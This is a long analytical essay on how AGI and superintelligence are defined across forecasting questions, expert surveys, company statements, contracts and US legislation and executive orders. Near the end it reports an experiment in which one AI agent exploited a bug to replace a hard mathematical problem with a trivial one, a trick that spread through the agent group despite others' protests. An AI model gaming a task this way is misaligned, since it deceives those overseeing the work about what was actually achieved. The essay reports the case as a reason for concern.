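2. Score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, which test common sense through pronouns. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", the solver has to say what "it" means. If "big" becomes "small", the answer changes.
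3. Match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, working from images of the pages. The system's training data may include fewer than ten SAT exams.
4. Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen alone and explore all 24 rooms within the equivalent of 100 hours of play.

Montezuma's Revenge is on the list because programs that did well at other Atari games failed at it. Even MuZero scored zero. A player has to climb ladders, dodge a skull and fetch a key before scoring any points, so a program that learns from its score has nothing to learn from at first.

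The system must also be "unified", so that it can, for example, explain its reasoning on an exam problem or describe its progress during the game. Four specialised programs behind one menu wouldn't count. The question resolves if someone demonstrates such a system or its developers credibly state that it meets the conditions. If people disagree, the question's author, listed on the site as Anthony, votes on it with two AI experts of his choice. The official date is the day somebody first publicly described the system and its abilities, which may be before the vote.

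The harder question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), also requires a single system. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* reproduces most of its conditions. The system must pass a two-hour "adversarial" Turing test, in which judges exchange text, images and audio with it and try to expose it as a machine. It must control a robot that can assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari, or an equivalent, from instructions written for people. It must also average 90% on multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects and solve 90% of the interview-level problems in the APPS programming benchmark on the first attempt.

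Different groups of forecasters can give different dates even under identical criteria. The betting site Manifold copied the harder question word for word in *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which shows an expected year of 2036. This average isn't directly comparable with a median, because a few bets on very distant dates raise an average much more.

### Every task, or every occupation

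AI Impacts, a research group, surveys people who have published at leading AI conferences. Its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* defines "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) as achieved when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts tells respondents to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to "Think feasibility, not adoption", so machines would count even if nobody adopted them. It defines "full automation of labor" as achieved when, for any occupation, people could build machines that do the work better and more cheaply than human workers.

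An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task can presumably do every occupation. Full automation should then come no later than HLMI. But researchers in the 2023 survey gave these dates:

| Chance that it is feasible | HLMI | Full automation of labor |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2027 | 2037 |
| 50% | 2047 | 2116 |

AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the gap does not simply reflect optimists getting one question and pessimists the other. AI Impacts offered several possible explanations without claiming to know the right one. If the two events are the same, the gap is a framing effect, meaning that wording alone changed people's answers. People may also think that a job is more than a list of tasks. Two other differences might matter. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. And respondents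 reached the question on full automation after estimating dates for particular occupations, including one they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about such occupations first may well lead people to give later dates.

Forecasts even depend on whether the question asks for a year or a probability. In the group's 2016 survey, researchers who were asked when HLMI would have a 50% chance of existing typically said in 40 years. Those who were asked for the probability of HLMI within 40 years typically said 30%.

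An update published in September 2026 put the 50% date for HLMI at 2042. Three years of rapid progress had moved the date by five years, compared with the 69-year difference between asking about "tasks" and asking about "occupations". The date for full automation is also unstable, having come forward by 48 years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, while the HLMI date came forward by 13.

AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* defines HLMI less strictly, as AI that is better than people at every *cognitive* task, leaving out physical work and the condition on cost. The survey's median forecast was 2030, which AI Futures describes as fairly aggressive. People who choose to answer the survey may expect fast progress whatever the definition.

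### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and a group of superforecasters, people with an exceptional record on earlier forecasts. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which covers the round from April and May 2026, defines AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. This definition doesn't require robots but is still very demanding, because a system that surpassed nearly all lawyers, programmers and translators but was only an average air-traffic controller wouldn't qualify.

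Panelists first estimated the chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed, and the median answer was 80%. They then gave a date, assuming this would happen. The median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

Together, the experts' two views imply a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, which is half of 80%. Quoting 2050 alone therefore makes AGI sound closer than it is on these views. The overall chance reaches 50% some years later, when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%.

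The panel's agreement settles the question, so participants are predicting other people's opinions as well as technology. A similar design caused trouble in an earlier round, when the Forecasting Research Institute asked what percentage of panelists would say, at the end of 2030, that progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. The Institute first reported the answers as if they were the probabilities of those outcomes. But someone who is certain that 30% of the panel will choose "rapid" and 60% "moderate" expects "moderate" to win, so they would give "rapid" a chance close to zero rather than 30%. After readers pointed this out, the Institute corrected its report and *Introducing LEAP*, the post that had announced the panel.

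The panel's dates may also be too late. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the Forecasting Research Institute says that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared various forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, and experts somewhat less. But people can be much too cautious about benchmarks and still be right about when AI will meet a definition that covers every desk job, because, as in software, strong benchmark scores may not carry over to the rest of the work.

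### One system against every definition

Suppose a company releases a language model, H, with the results that AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) lists for GPT-6 Astra. H matches Astra on FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-3, and scores 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools and 72.6% on a test of operating a computer.

H can also handle robots about as well as Claude could in 2026. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, describes a set of tasks for a four-legged robot. In August 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 could do none of them on its own. In May 2026, Opus 4.7 did all of them except repositioning a ball, in nine minutes and 35 seconds. The company has published nothing else about H.

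| Condition | Does H meet it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| *Weakly general:* typed Turing test | Undecided | Nobody has put H through a contest like the Loebner Prize |
| Winograd schemas, 90% | Probably | Much weaker models came close, but H has no published score |
| SAT mathematics | On the score, yes; on training data, probably not | H has almost certainly read more than ten SAT exams online |
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | Undecided | No published attempt |
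| *First general:* two-hour Turing test | Undecided | No published attempt |
| Assembling the model car | Not shown | Moving a robot around a room is much easier than fitting small parts |
| 57-subject questions, 90% | Almost certainly | Leading models passed 90% in 2024 |
| APPS programming problems, 90% | Undecided | No published score |
| *HLMI* | No | One task that people do better or more cheaply is enough to fail |
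| *Full automation of labor* | No | H can't do an electrician's job |
| *Forecasting Research Institute's AGI* | No, but the panel would decide | H would have to beat top professionals in every desk job |

Whether H would pass the Turing tests is harder to predict than it looks. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, people who chatted for five minutes with both GPT-4.5 and a person picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, but a five-minute chat is a weaker test than two hours with a determined judge. H could also fail by being too capable, since a judge might ask for a research-level proof and realize that no person could produce one in a minute.

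The SAT condition is outdated. It was written in 2020, when it was reasonable to imagine a system trained on a small, known collection of exams. Today's models learn from a large part of the web, which may include more exams than the condition allows. A strict judge would therefore have to rule out even a system that does research mathematics.

The conditions for the video game are unclear in several ways. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* illustrates this with a run of a different game. The game stayed paused while Astra thought, so about two hours of play took 24 hours. Both figures are under the 100-hour limit, but Astra received the player's position as data as well as screenshots, and *Montezuma's Revenge* must be learned from the screen. A model may also have read descriptions of all 24 rooms, and the Metaculus text doesn't make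 clear whether such a model would have "learned" the game in the required sense.

H is a single model, so it seems to meet the "unified" condition, at least if the harness that stores its notes counts as part of the system. Company announcements are often less clear about whether one system has all the abilities they describe. AGI Society points out that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof came from a model other than Astra, and that when abilities are spread over several systems, no single system has them all.

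Some people think the easier question is practically settled. Blockchain News reports a claim by Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor, that AI had met three of the four conditions by February 2026. The blog post *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* calls the question "resolved in spirit" and argues that even the game condition is met as originally intended. Its evidence is that Operator, OpenAI's first computer-using agent, finished a simplified game that the blogger had made. This is weak evidence because Operator got stuck on the ladder until the blogger explained that the ladder was moving.

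H's maker could perhaps resolve the easier question in an afternoon by running the game and issuing a statement, if the judges overlooked the SAT rule. A general claim to have built AGI wouldn't be enough. In Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, says he believes OpenAI has reached AGI but leaves users to decide whether Astra qualifies. He does not claim that it has met these four conditions. No company has much commercial reason to test a new model on a 1980s video game, so the Metaculus date is partly a forecast of whether anyone will run that test.

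### Why the "weakly general" date moved to 2028 and back

According to The Decoder, the median in early 2020 was about 25 years later than the January 2026 it reported in a later article. January 2026 came and went without a resolution. Saved copies of Metaculus pages show what happened next:

| Copy from | Weakly general system | First general system |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | July 2032 |
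| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 |
| 20 June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | February 2033 |
| 26 July 2026 | 23 August 2028 | October 2032 |
| 26 October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |

Between August 2025 and July 2026, the forecast date for a weakly general system moved 16 months later, while models improved greatly. The passage of time could produce this change even if forecasters had not become more pessimistic.

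In August 2025 the crowd put a 25% chance on dates before 9 January 2026 and a 75% chance on dates before 5 June 2030. When 9 January passed without a resolution, a forecaster who had learned nothing else should have dropped the first 25% and rescaled the rest. The new median is the date that originally had 62.5% of the probability before it. If the probability between the original median in April 2027 and June 2030 was spread evenly, that date is in November 2028. The median can therefore move later as time passes without a resolution, even if forecasters don't change their views about how AI develops.

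The harder question gives some support for this explanation. In August 2025, forecasters put only a 25% chance on dates before late November 2027, so very little of the probability was on dates that had passed by July 2026. The question's median moved by just three months over that period. If forecasters had become generally more pessimistic about AI, both medians should have moved later.

The calculation shows that the passage of time could account for the whole delay, but not that it did. Many forecasters never update their entries, and the site doesn't combine them by the textbook rule. The group of forecasters may also have changed. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* warns that this alone can move an aggregate, so it follows named individuals. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of AI Futures moved their AGI dates later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. Some of the 2025 delay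 may therefore reflect a real change of opinion, but their forecasts don't support that explanation for the further delay in the first half of 2026.

Alternatively, forecasters may have gradually realised that nobody was running the old tests. This would explain why only the easier question slipped, but we have little direct evidence for it. The reasons users list on the site don't help much. In October 2025, for example, the "key factors" under Anthony's question included an AI enrolling at an art university in Vienna, which had 22 votes.

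A related question suggests that the game may be less of an obstacle than the other conditions. Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021) allows only 30 minutes of play instead of 100 hours. One copy shows a median of 29 January 2026, well before any date in the table for a weakly general system. Either its 61 forecasters were unusually optimistic, or people expected the other conditions to cause more delay than the game. A specialised program could also settle the 30-minute question, whereas the question about a weakly general system requires a single system that meets all the conditions.

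By late October 2026 both dates had moved sharply earlier. The timing suggests that GPT-6 Astra's release in September and that autumn's mathematical results contributed, though nobody has shown this. By then, the Metaculus forecast included a 25% chance of dates before 23 September 2026, more than a month in the past. Forecasters who chose those dates may have thought that an existing system already met the conditions and that the judges would eventually agree. Some of the entries may also have been out of date.

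### Exact conditions or a judge

Exact conditions let people who disagree about what intelligence is agree on who won a bet. But the conditions stand in for something broader, and a system could meet them without having that broader ability, or have it without meeting them. H is far more capable than anyone had in mind in 2020, yet it might fail because of its training data. A company could also build a system specifically to meet the harder question's four conditions, and it might be useless for most other work. In a small Manifold market, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, bettors gave a 76% chance that the system that resolves the Metaculus question won't seem like AGI to the market's creator.

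Broad definitions come closer to what people care about, but nobody can test a system on every task, so somebody has to judge whether it qualifies. Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* left the decision to agreement among "industry experts". One user refused to bet, saying such experts are biased. A question in a 2022 forecasting tournament relied on a single judge, asking when Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI existed. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance by 2030 and 20.5% by 2050, while experts gave 3% and 45.5%. Part of that difference could come from different guesses about how strict Bostrom would be.

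A panel reduces any one person's influence, but it takes longer to decide, and its members may use different standards. The exact questions need judges too, because Metaculus staff must decide whether a Turing test was well designed and whether another assembly job is similar enough to building the Ferrari.

A prediction that sounds easy to check can still be vague. *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) discusses its writer's January 2026 prediction that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. After news that AI had proved dozens of theorems, she concluded that she had been wrong, but when she checked, she found the case more ambiguous than she had assumed.

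### Proposals for better questions

One remedy is to require most of the conditions on a list instead of all of them. Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage proposed ten very different tasks and said that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality. If a system has an independent 90% chance of passing each task, it has only a 35% chance of passing all ten but a 93% chance of passing at least eight. A single badly chosen or obsolete condition then can't delay the result for years, which the SAT rule might do.

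The AI Futures survey avoids much of the problem by asking about measurable quantities, such as benchmark scores and company revenue, over the coming year. Forecasters can then learn from their mistakes quickly. For 2025, participants were about right on benchmarks, underestimated revenue growth and overestimated public attention to AI. But even a good forecast of next year's scores is of little help in predicting when AI will be able to do most jobs.

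*Long list of AI questions*, a set of proposals for research funders, separates questions that suit a forecasting tournament from those that would take too much effort to resolve, though it describes the boundary as fairly arbitrary. Metaculus wants explicit, rigorous conditions, while Manifold accepts almost anything, so a question too vague for Metaculus may suit Manifold.

Giving the same forecasters several definitions at once would also help, because it would separate the effect of wording from the effect of who answers. AI forecasters could make this cheap. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, they now match or beat the best people on ordinary forecasting questions. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier, they were significantly worse at conditional questions ("if this happens, how likely is that?").

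Conditional questions can link a forecast date for AGI to the consequences of its arrival. Metaculus already asks what economic growth will be five years after AGI. In October 2026 the median answer was 7.4% a year, more than double the usual rate but a quarter of Davidson's threshold for explosive growth. Only 35 people had answered, and they may have had different kinds of AGI in mind.

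## The word superintelligence in forecasts, company plans and government orders

People use "superintelligence" even more loosely than "AGI". Some researchers use it to mean a machine that outperforms whole scientific fields at almost everything. Since September 2026, US government agencies have had to use the word for all AI, including programs that recommend films.

### Good's ultraintelligent machine

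The strict sense goes back to I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He thought people would probably build one before 2000, and that it would be the last invention they needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

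His argument for an intelligence explosion has four steps:

1. People build a machine that far surpasses everyone at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so the machine is better at that too.
3. People designed this machine, so a better designer can produce a better one.
4. The new machine can do the same, and so on, until human intelligence is left far behind.

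The second step follows from the definition, and the third is plausible. The fourth fails if the difficulty of finding improvements grows faster than the machines' ability to find them, as Cunningham and colleagues showed with their model.

Game results are evidence mainly about the first step, and only for one activity at a time. AlphaZero is also a small-scale analogue of the fourth, because it improved by learning from its own play. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, counts this as a form of recursive improvement through data, with the program's design fixed, whereas Good meant improvements to the design. AlphaZero's improvement also levelled off. In chess, it overtook Stockfish after about four hours of training and gained much less in the remaining five, although chess may leave little room above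 that level.

The Lean-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge found with Claude in November 2026 is better evidence for the first step. It shows AI contributing to some of the hardest intellectual work people do, and AI research uses a lot of mathematics. But one proof can't justify the word "every", and it doesn't show whether each generation of AI makes the next easier to build. Measurements of AI research so far suggest that the loop has not been sustaining itself.

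Good also made a stronger assumption than his argument requires. A system could start the loop by being very good at AI research alone, even if it couldn't handle diplomacy or run a hospital.

### The milestones of AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published in April 2025, treats that possibility as a separate stage. In the scenario, AI passes four milestones on the way to superintelligence:

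| Milestone | What the system can do | Date in the scenario | Speed of AI research compared with people alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | All the coding that the company's best engineer does, much faster and in many cheap copies | March 2027 | 5 times |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Everything the best AI researcher does, including choosing the experiments | August 2027 | 25 times |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, far better than the best person | November 2027 | 250 times |
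| Superintelligence | Every cognitive task, far better than the best person | December 2027 | 2,000 times |

These milestones need different evidence. A coding benchmark is relevant to the first, but a system can write excellent code for an experiment that isn't worth running. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' shadow evaluations had roughly this problem. They ran hundreds of experiments competently but chose them badly. Someone can therefore expect a superhuman coder soon and still doubt that a superhuman researcher will follow within five months.

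Separate milestones also let readers see the assumptions behind the dates. The forecast estimates that people working without AI help would need about 95 years to get from the third milestone to the fourth. At 250 times the normal speed, that work would take four and a half months, and at 2,000 times it would take two and a half weeks, so a gap of one month is consistent with these figures. If a shortage of chips for experiments kept the speed-up to ten times, the same work would take more than nine years.

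Readers can also check the scenario's predictions one stage at a time. If no superhuman coder exists by the end of 2027, they will know that the scenario was too fast, without having to agree on what superintelligence is. That would not refute everything the forecasters believe, because they presented 2027 as a plausible year and some already expected the milestones later. The last step is the hardest to check. Being far better at AI research may help a system become good at everything else, but medicine and politics involve evidence that it can't generate in a data centre.

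### What companies call superintelligence

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026 that the world might be only a couple of years away from "early versions of true superintelligence". He suggested that by the end of 2028, more of the world's intellectual capacity could be inside data centres than outside them. He also said that a superintelligence would, at some point in its development, run a major company better than any executive and do better research than the best scientists.

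Those last two comparisons set a demanding standard that one could imagine testing. But an "early version" doesn't have to meet it, since Altman said only that a superintelligence would reach that level at some point. The claim about intellectual capacity sounds more exact but is harder to check, because nobody has a unit for it. Counting arithmetic operations would give a different answer from counting useful discoveries.

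In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg wrote in a letter, *Personal Superintelligence*, that superintelligence was "now in sight". He said Meta would put it in people's hands to help them pursue their own goals, for example through glasses that see and hear what the wearer sees and hears. He contrasted this with companies that wanted to automate all valuable work centrally. "Personal" describes who directs the system and for what purpose, not how capable it is. One of Zuckerberg's examples was helping someone be a better friend, which a fairly modest assistant could do.

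Microsoft's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (2025) describes a system that was tested on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The system started with a short description of each patient and had to ask questions and order tests, each of which had a price. Its most accurate configuration got 85.5% of the diagnoses right, while 21 doctors who tried a sample of the cases averaged 20%.

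This test was harder than a quiz because the system had to find out what it needed to know, and the result is strong evidence of expert performance at one task. But the doctors worked without the colleagues, reference books and search engines they would normally use for such cases. Every case also had a known diagnosis unusual enough for a journal to print, so the test doesn't show how the system would perform in an ordinary clinic, where many patients have nothing seriously wrong.

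That November Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, proposed "humanist superintelligence", meaning very advanced AI that always serves people. He wanted systems that solve particular problems, tend to specialise, and operate within limits. His definition drops Bostrom's condition for excluding narrow programs, so AlphaFold would arguably qualify. His reason was safety, since a system that can do only one thing should be easier to control. Drexler had made a similar case for AI services, though he presented them as an alternative to a single superintelligent agent.

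Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, was more careful when he remarked that models are in many ways already superintelligent in mathematics. He named the field, so readers can compare the claim with what models have proved. The remark becomes misleading only if someone repeats it without "in mathematics". He also qualified it with "in many ways", because finding proofs is only part of a mathematician's job, and models have shown much less skill at deciding which theories are worth building.

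### A definition based on whole research fields

*From AGI to ASI* defines superintelligence much more strictly than any of these companies do. Genewein and colleagues use AGI for a system at about the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. An artificial superintelligence (ASI) must outperform large groups of experts at virtually everything people do. They don't count AlphaGo or AlphaFold as ASI, since each is superhuman in only one domain.

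By this standard, an ASI would have to reliably outperform groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years, and take perhaps a tenth of the time or less. The imaginary experts have only the technology of 2010, because otherwise they could build an ASI themselves and let it solve the problem.

The comparison is with groups because one AI system can run as millions of copies that share what they learn. Bostrom excluded companies and scientific communities from his definition because he didn't consider them intellects, but here they are the standard that a superintelligence has to beat.

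Genewein and colleagues also considered defining ASI as a system that performs equally well with or without a large group of human helpers. They thought this definition would probably be harder to meet, and that it could mislead because people would still have to direct the system towards results they found worthwhile.

The definition is quite precise, but it would be hard to test whether a system meets it. A direct comparison on just one problem would occupy tens of thousands of experts for a decade. The report acknowledges that designing a practical test of general superhuman intelligence is an unsolved problem.

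The report also discusses another possible mark of superintelligence, the ability to invent new conceptual frameworks. Alexander Lerchner, one of the co-authors, argues that computation alone can't discover fundamentally new concepts without an experiencing agent to connect symbols to physical reality. Models trained mainly on human writing might then recombine existing concepts very quickly without getting beyond them. The report calls this hypothesis the "abstraction barrier". If it holds, a single model might stall near human level, and "true ASI" would have to form new concepts from raw data and test them against the world, at the speed of chemical reactions and other physical processes. But the report doesn't include concept invention in its definition of ASI and allows that large groups of models might reach ASI anyway.

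Genewein and colleagues imagine a modern model trained on just as much text, but text containing only the scientific knowledge from before Newton. They think it very unlikely that this model could reason its way to general relativity without concepts such as calculus and electromagnetism. They are probably right, but no person in 1650 could have done it either. Physicists needed more than two centuries of new instruments and experiments, so the example compares a model that has only old books with a civilisation that could keep making observations. Demis Hassabis has suggested the fairer test of training a model only on data up to 1911 and checking whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

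AlphaZero is some evidence against the idea that no computer can find new concepts. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Lisa Schut and colleagues at DeepMind extracted from it chess concepts that went beyond those they found in human games. Four grandmasters then studied examples and became better at finding the program's moves in similar positions. AlphaZero had learned from its own experience, which suggests that any difficulty lies in learning from human text. But chess is a closed world with exact rules, so the result doesn't show that a program could find a new concept in physics.

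### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

Undefined terms are a more immediate problem in contracts, because money depends on them. When Microsoft invested a billion dollars in OpenAI in 2019, it obtained rights to OpenAI's technology, but not to AGI. OpenAI's charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. The clause excluding AGI included no test for whether a system met that definition. OpenAI's board would decide, although OpenAI would gain from declaring that it had built AGI.

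In December 2024 *The Information* reported that the companies had privately agreed in 2023 on a financial definition of AGI. OpenAI would reach it when it had systems that could generate about $100 billion in profits, the most that its early investors were entitled to. Profit is measurable, but it is poor evidence of generality. A narrow system that excelled at placing advertisements might earn that much, while a system that could do any office job might not if competitors sold something similar cheaply. Someone would also have had to judge whether a system could generate the profits before it had done so.

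The companies couldn't settle on a definition of AGI, and they later made less of their agreement depend on the term. Their October 2025 agreement required an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. It also gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's models until 2032, including those built after AGI, so Microsoft would lose much less if OpenAI made such a declaration. In April 2026 they revised the agreement again so that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue until 2030, whatever OpenAI's technology achieved.

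### Proposals to ban superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, published its *Statement on Superintelligence* in October 2025. The statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support for it and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably. The signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the political strategist Steve Bannon.

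The statement describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". This is close to Bostrom's definition, which also requires AI to exceed humans by a wide margin and in nearly every domain. The description identifies what the signatories fear, but a prohibition has to apply before anyone builds such a system, and developers may not know what a model can do until they have trained it.

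In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced bills that would make the idea enforceable. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, sets a much lower bar for superintelligence. It covers AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could easily be modified to do so. The summary doesn't specify which people the AI must match or how broad the range must be. AGI as many people define it would qualify, and perhaps the leading models of 2026 would too. AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity would also count.

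The bill itself may be stricter. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* says the bill defines superintelligence as AI that surpasses human abilities across most fields or could take actions capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. The difference matters because individuals who recklessly break some of the provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* notes that regulators would have to decide when improvements across many abilities had gone too far.

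The bill is clearer about which AI development would have to pause until a new federal department had safety rules in place. According to The Standard, the pause would generally cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, and the head of the department would adjust that number every year. A company can estimate how many operations it will use before training starts. But computing is only a rough guide to capability, and as algorithms improve, developers can build an equally capable system with less computing. Neither chamber had passed its bill by early December, and Sanders planned to revive the legislation in January.

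### The US order of September 2026

Six days after Sanders introduced his bill, President Donald Trump signed *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order that applied almost the same term to all AI. It tells agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in letters, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents, as far as the law permits. Agencies don't have to change old contracts or regulations. The full text is in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*.

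The order uses the term in two ways. Its opening section describes frontier systems as amplifying human ingenuity and opening up new forms of creativity. But its definition covers everything that federal law already calls artificial intelligence. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* summarises that law as covering machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. Deep Blue and a program that recommends films both fit this description. The order therefore applies the term to nearly every narrow system that Bostrom's definition was meant to exclude.

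Trump had called for the change at the United Nations a week earlier because the word "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. The White House was already using the new term that week for America.gov, a website that uses Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok to answer questions about government services.

The order also gave the president's assistant for science and technology 60 days, until 28 November, to propose legislative language for a federal definition. The proposal had to reflect the capabilities in the opening section and assess whether the new definition should replace the legal definition of AI. No public version seems to have appeared by the end of November, but the proposal may exist, because the order requires only that the president receive it. If the new definition were narrow, agencies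 would need another name for the ordinary AI that no longer qualified.

Trump has meanwhile tried to extend the term to companies. He said that the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates companies that sell shares to the public, would soon make the term mandatory. Bramwell (2026), in *Trump Says SEC Plans to Mandate Use of ‘Super Intelligence’ Term*, reprints Bloomberg's report of the statement, dated the day the proposal was due. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) explains that the SEC could issue guidance or question companies about their filings. A binding rule would probably require a formal process with a cost-benefit analysis, and companies might sue on free-speech grounds. Neither the White House nor the SEC immediately gave details.

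In 2024 the SEC fined two investment firms a total of $400,000 for overstating their use of AI. A rule of the kind Trump described could require a company to overstate its AI to investors, for example by calling a customer-service chatbot a super intelligence.

### One forecast under eight definitions

Consider the forecast "Superintelligence will exist by the end of 2028." The table shows how it stood in early December 2026 under each meaning.

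| Meaning | What has to exist | Is the forecast true? |
|---|---|---|
| The US order | Any AI in the legal sense | Yes, and it has been for decades |
| Turner's remark | A system far better than people at mathematics | Arguably already, at least for finding proofs |
| Microsoft's medical sense | A system far better than doctors at diagnosis | Arguably already on hard published cases; unknown for ordinary patients |
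| The summary by Sanders and Casar | A system that matches people across a broad range of tasks | Arguably already, depending on the people and the range |
| Zuckerberg's personal sense | An assistant that helps people pursue their own goals | Unclear, because the letter sets no threshold |
| *AI 2027* | A system far better than the best person at every cognitive task | Not yet |
| The 2025 statement | A system significantly better than everyone at essentially all cognitive tasks | Not yet |
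| Genewein and colleagues | A system better than tens of thousands of experts at virtually everything | Not yet, and a direct test couldn't finish by 2028 |

If by the end of 2028 the best system could prove theorems and diagnose rare diseases better than anyone, but couldn't run a hospital ward for a year, the forecast would be true in the first four rows and false in the last three. Two people could agree on every fact about the system and still disagree about whether the forecast was right.

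### Marketing terms and early warnings

Critics of loose terms complain that they serve as marketing and make forecasts hard to prove wrong. The US order is the clearest example of marketing. Hindustan Times reports that the new name was meant to improve public opinion of AI, at a time when 71% of people in a Quinnipiac University poll wanted stricter guardrails. The companies' uses are less blatant. Microsoft explained what it meant by "humanist superintelligence", and its explanation should not lead readers to expect an all-powerful machine. But far more people see the name of a product or laboratory than read the essay behind it, and a company benefits when researchers it wants to hire or investors take the word in its grander sense.

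Altman's forecasts illustrate the second complaint. In September 2024 he wrote that superintelligence might arrive in "a few thousand days", which could mean anything from March 2030 (two thousand days) to 2049 (nine thousand). His later forecast was for "early versions", so OpenAI could present almost any strong model of 2028 as a success. Someone who insists that superintelligence is impossible can exploit the same vagueness by responding to each new result with another condition, such as the ability to invent new concepts.

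People who warn about superintelligence reply that they can't wait for an exact definition. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Yudkowsky argued that there will be no agreed sign that the danger has become real, so people who wait for one will probably wait too long. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, objected that vague statements like the 2025 statement can't be turned into policy. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed it, described it as a proposal to require adequate safety measures for a technology that its developers think might cause human extinction.

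The reply is convincing for warnings that explain how the harm would happen. If AI systems become much better than people at planning and persuasion, people may lose the ability to correct them, and that reasoning doesn't depend on exactly where superintelligence begins. Systems that fall far short of the strict definitions have already shown some of the behaviour behind these worries. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which a group of AI agents had to prove mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread through the group. Other agents protested and tried to alert the organisers, but could not stop it.

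It is much less convincing as a defence of dated forecasts or criminal penalties. Altman could have named a task that a system would do by 2028, as *AI 2027* did for its superhuman coder. A prosecutor would need to know whether a model that matches average office workers at fifty tasks is illegal, and "a broad range" doesn't settle that.

The US order also makes it harder for a federal safety office to warn the public about a system that might surpass people at nearly everything. The most obvious name for such a system is "superintelligence", which the government already uses for a website about passports and Medicare.
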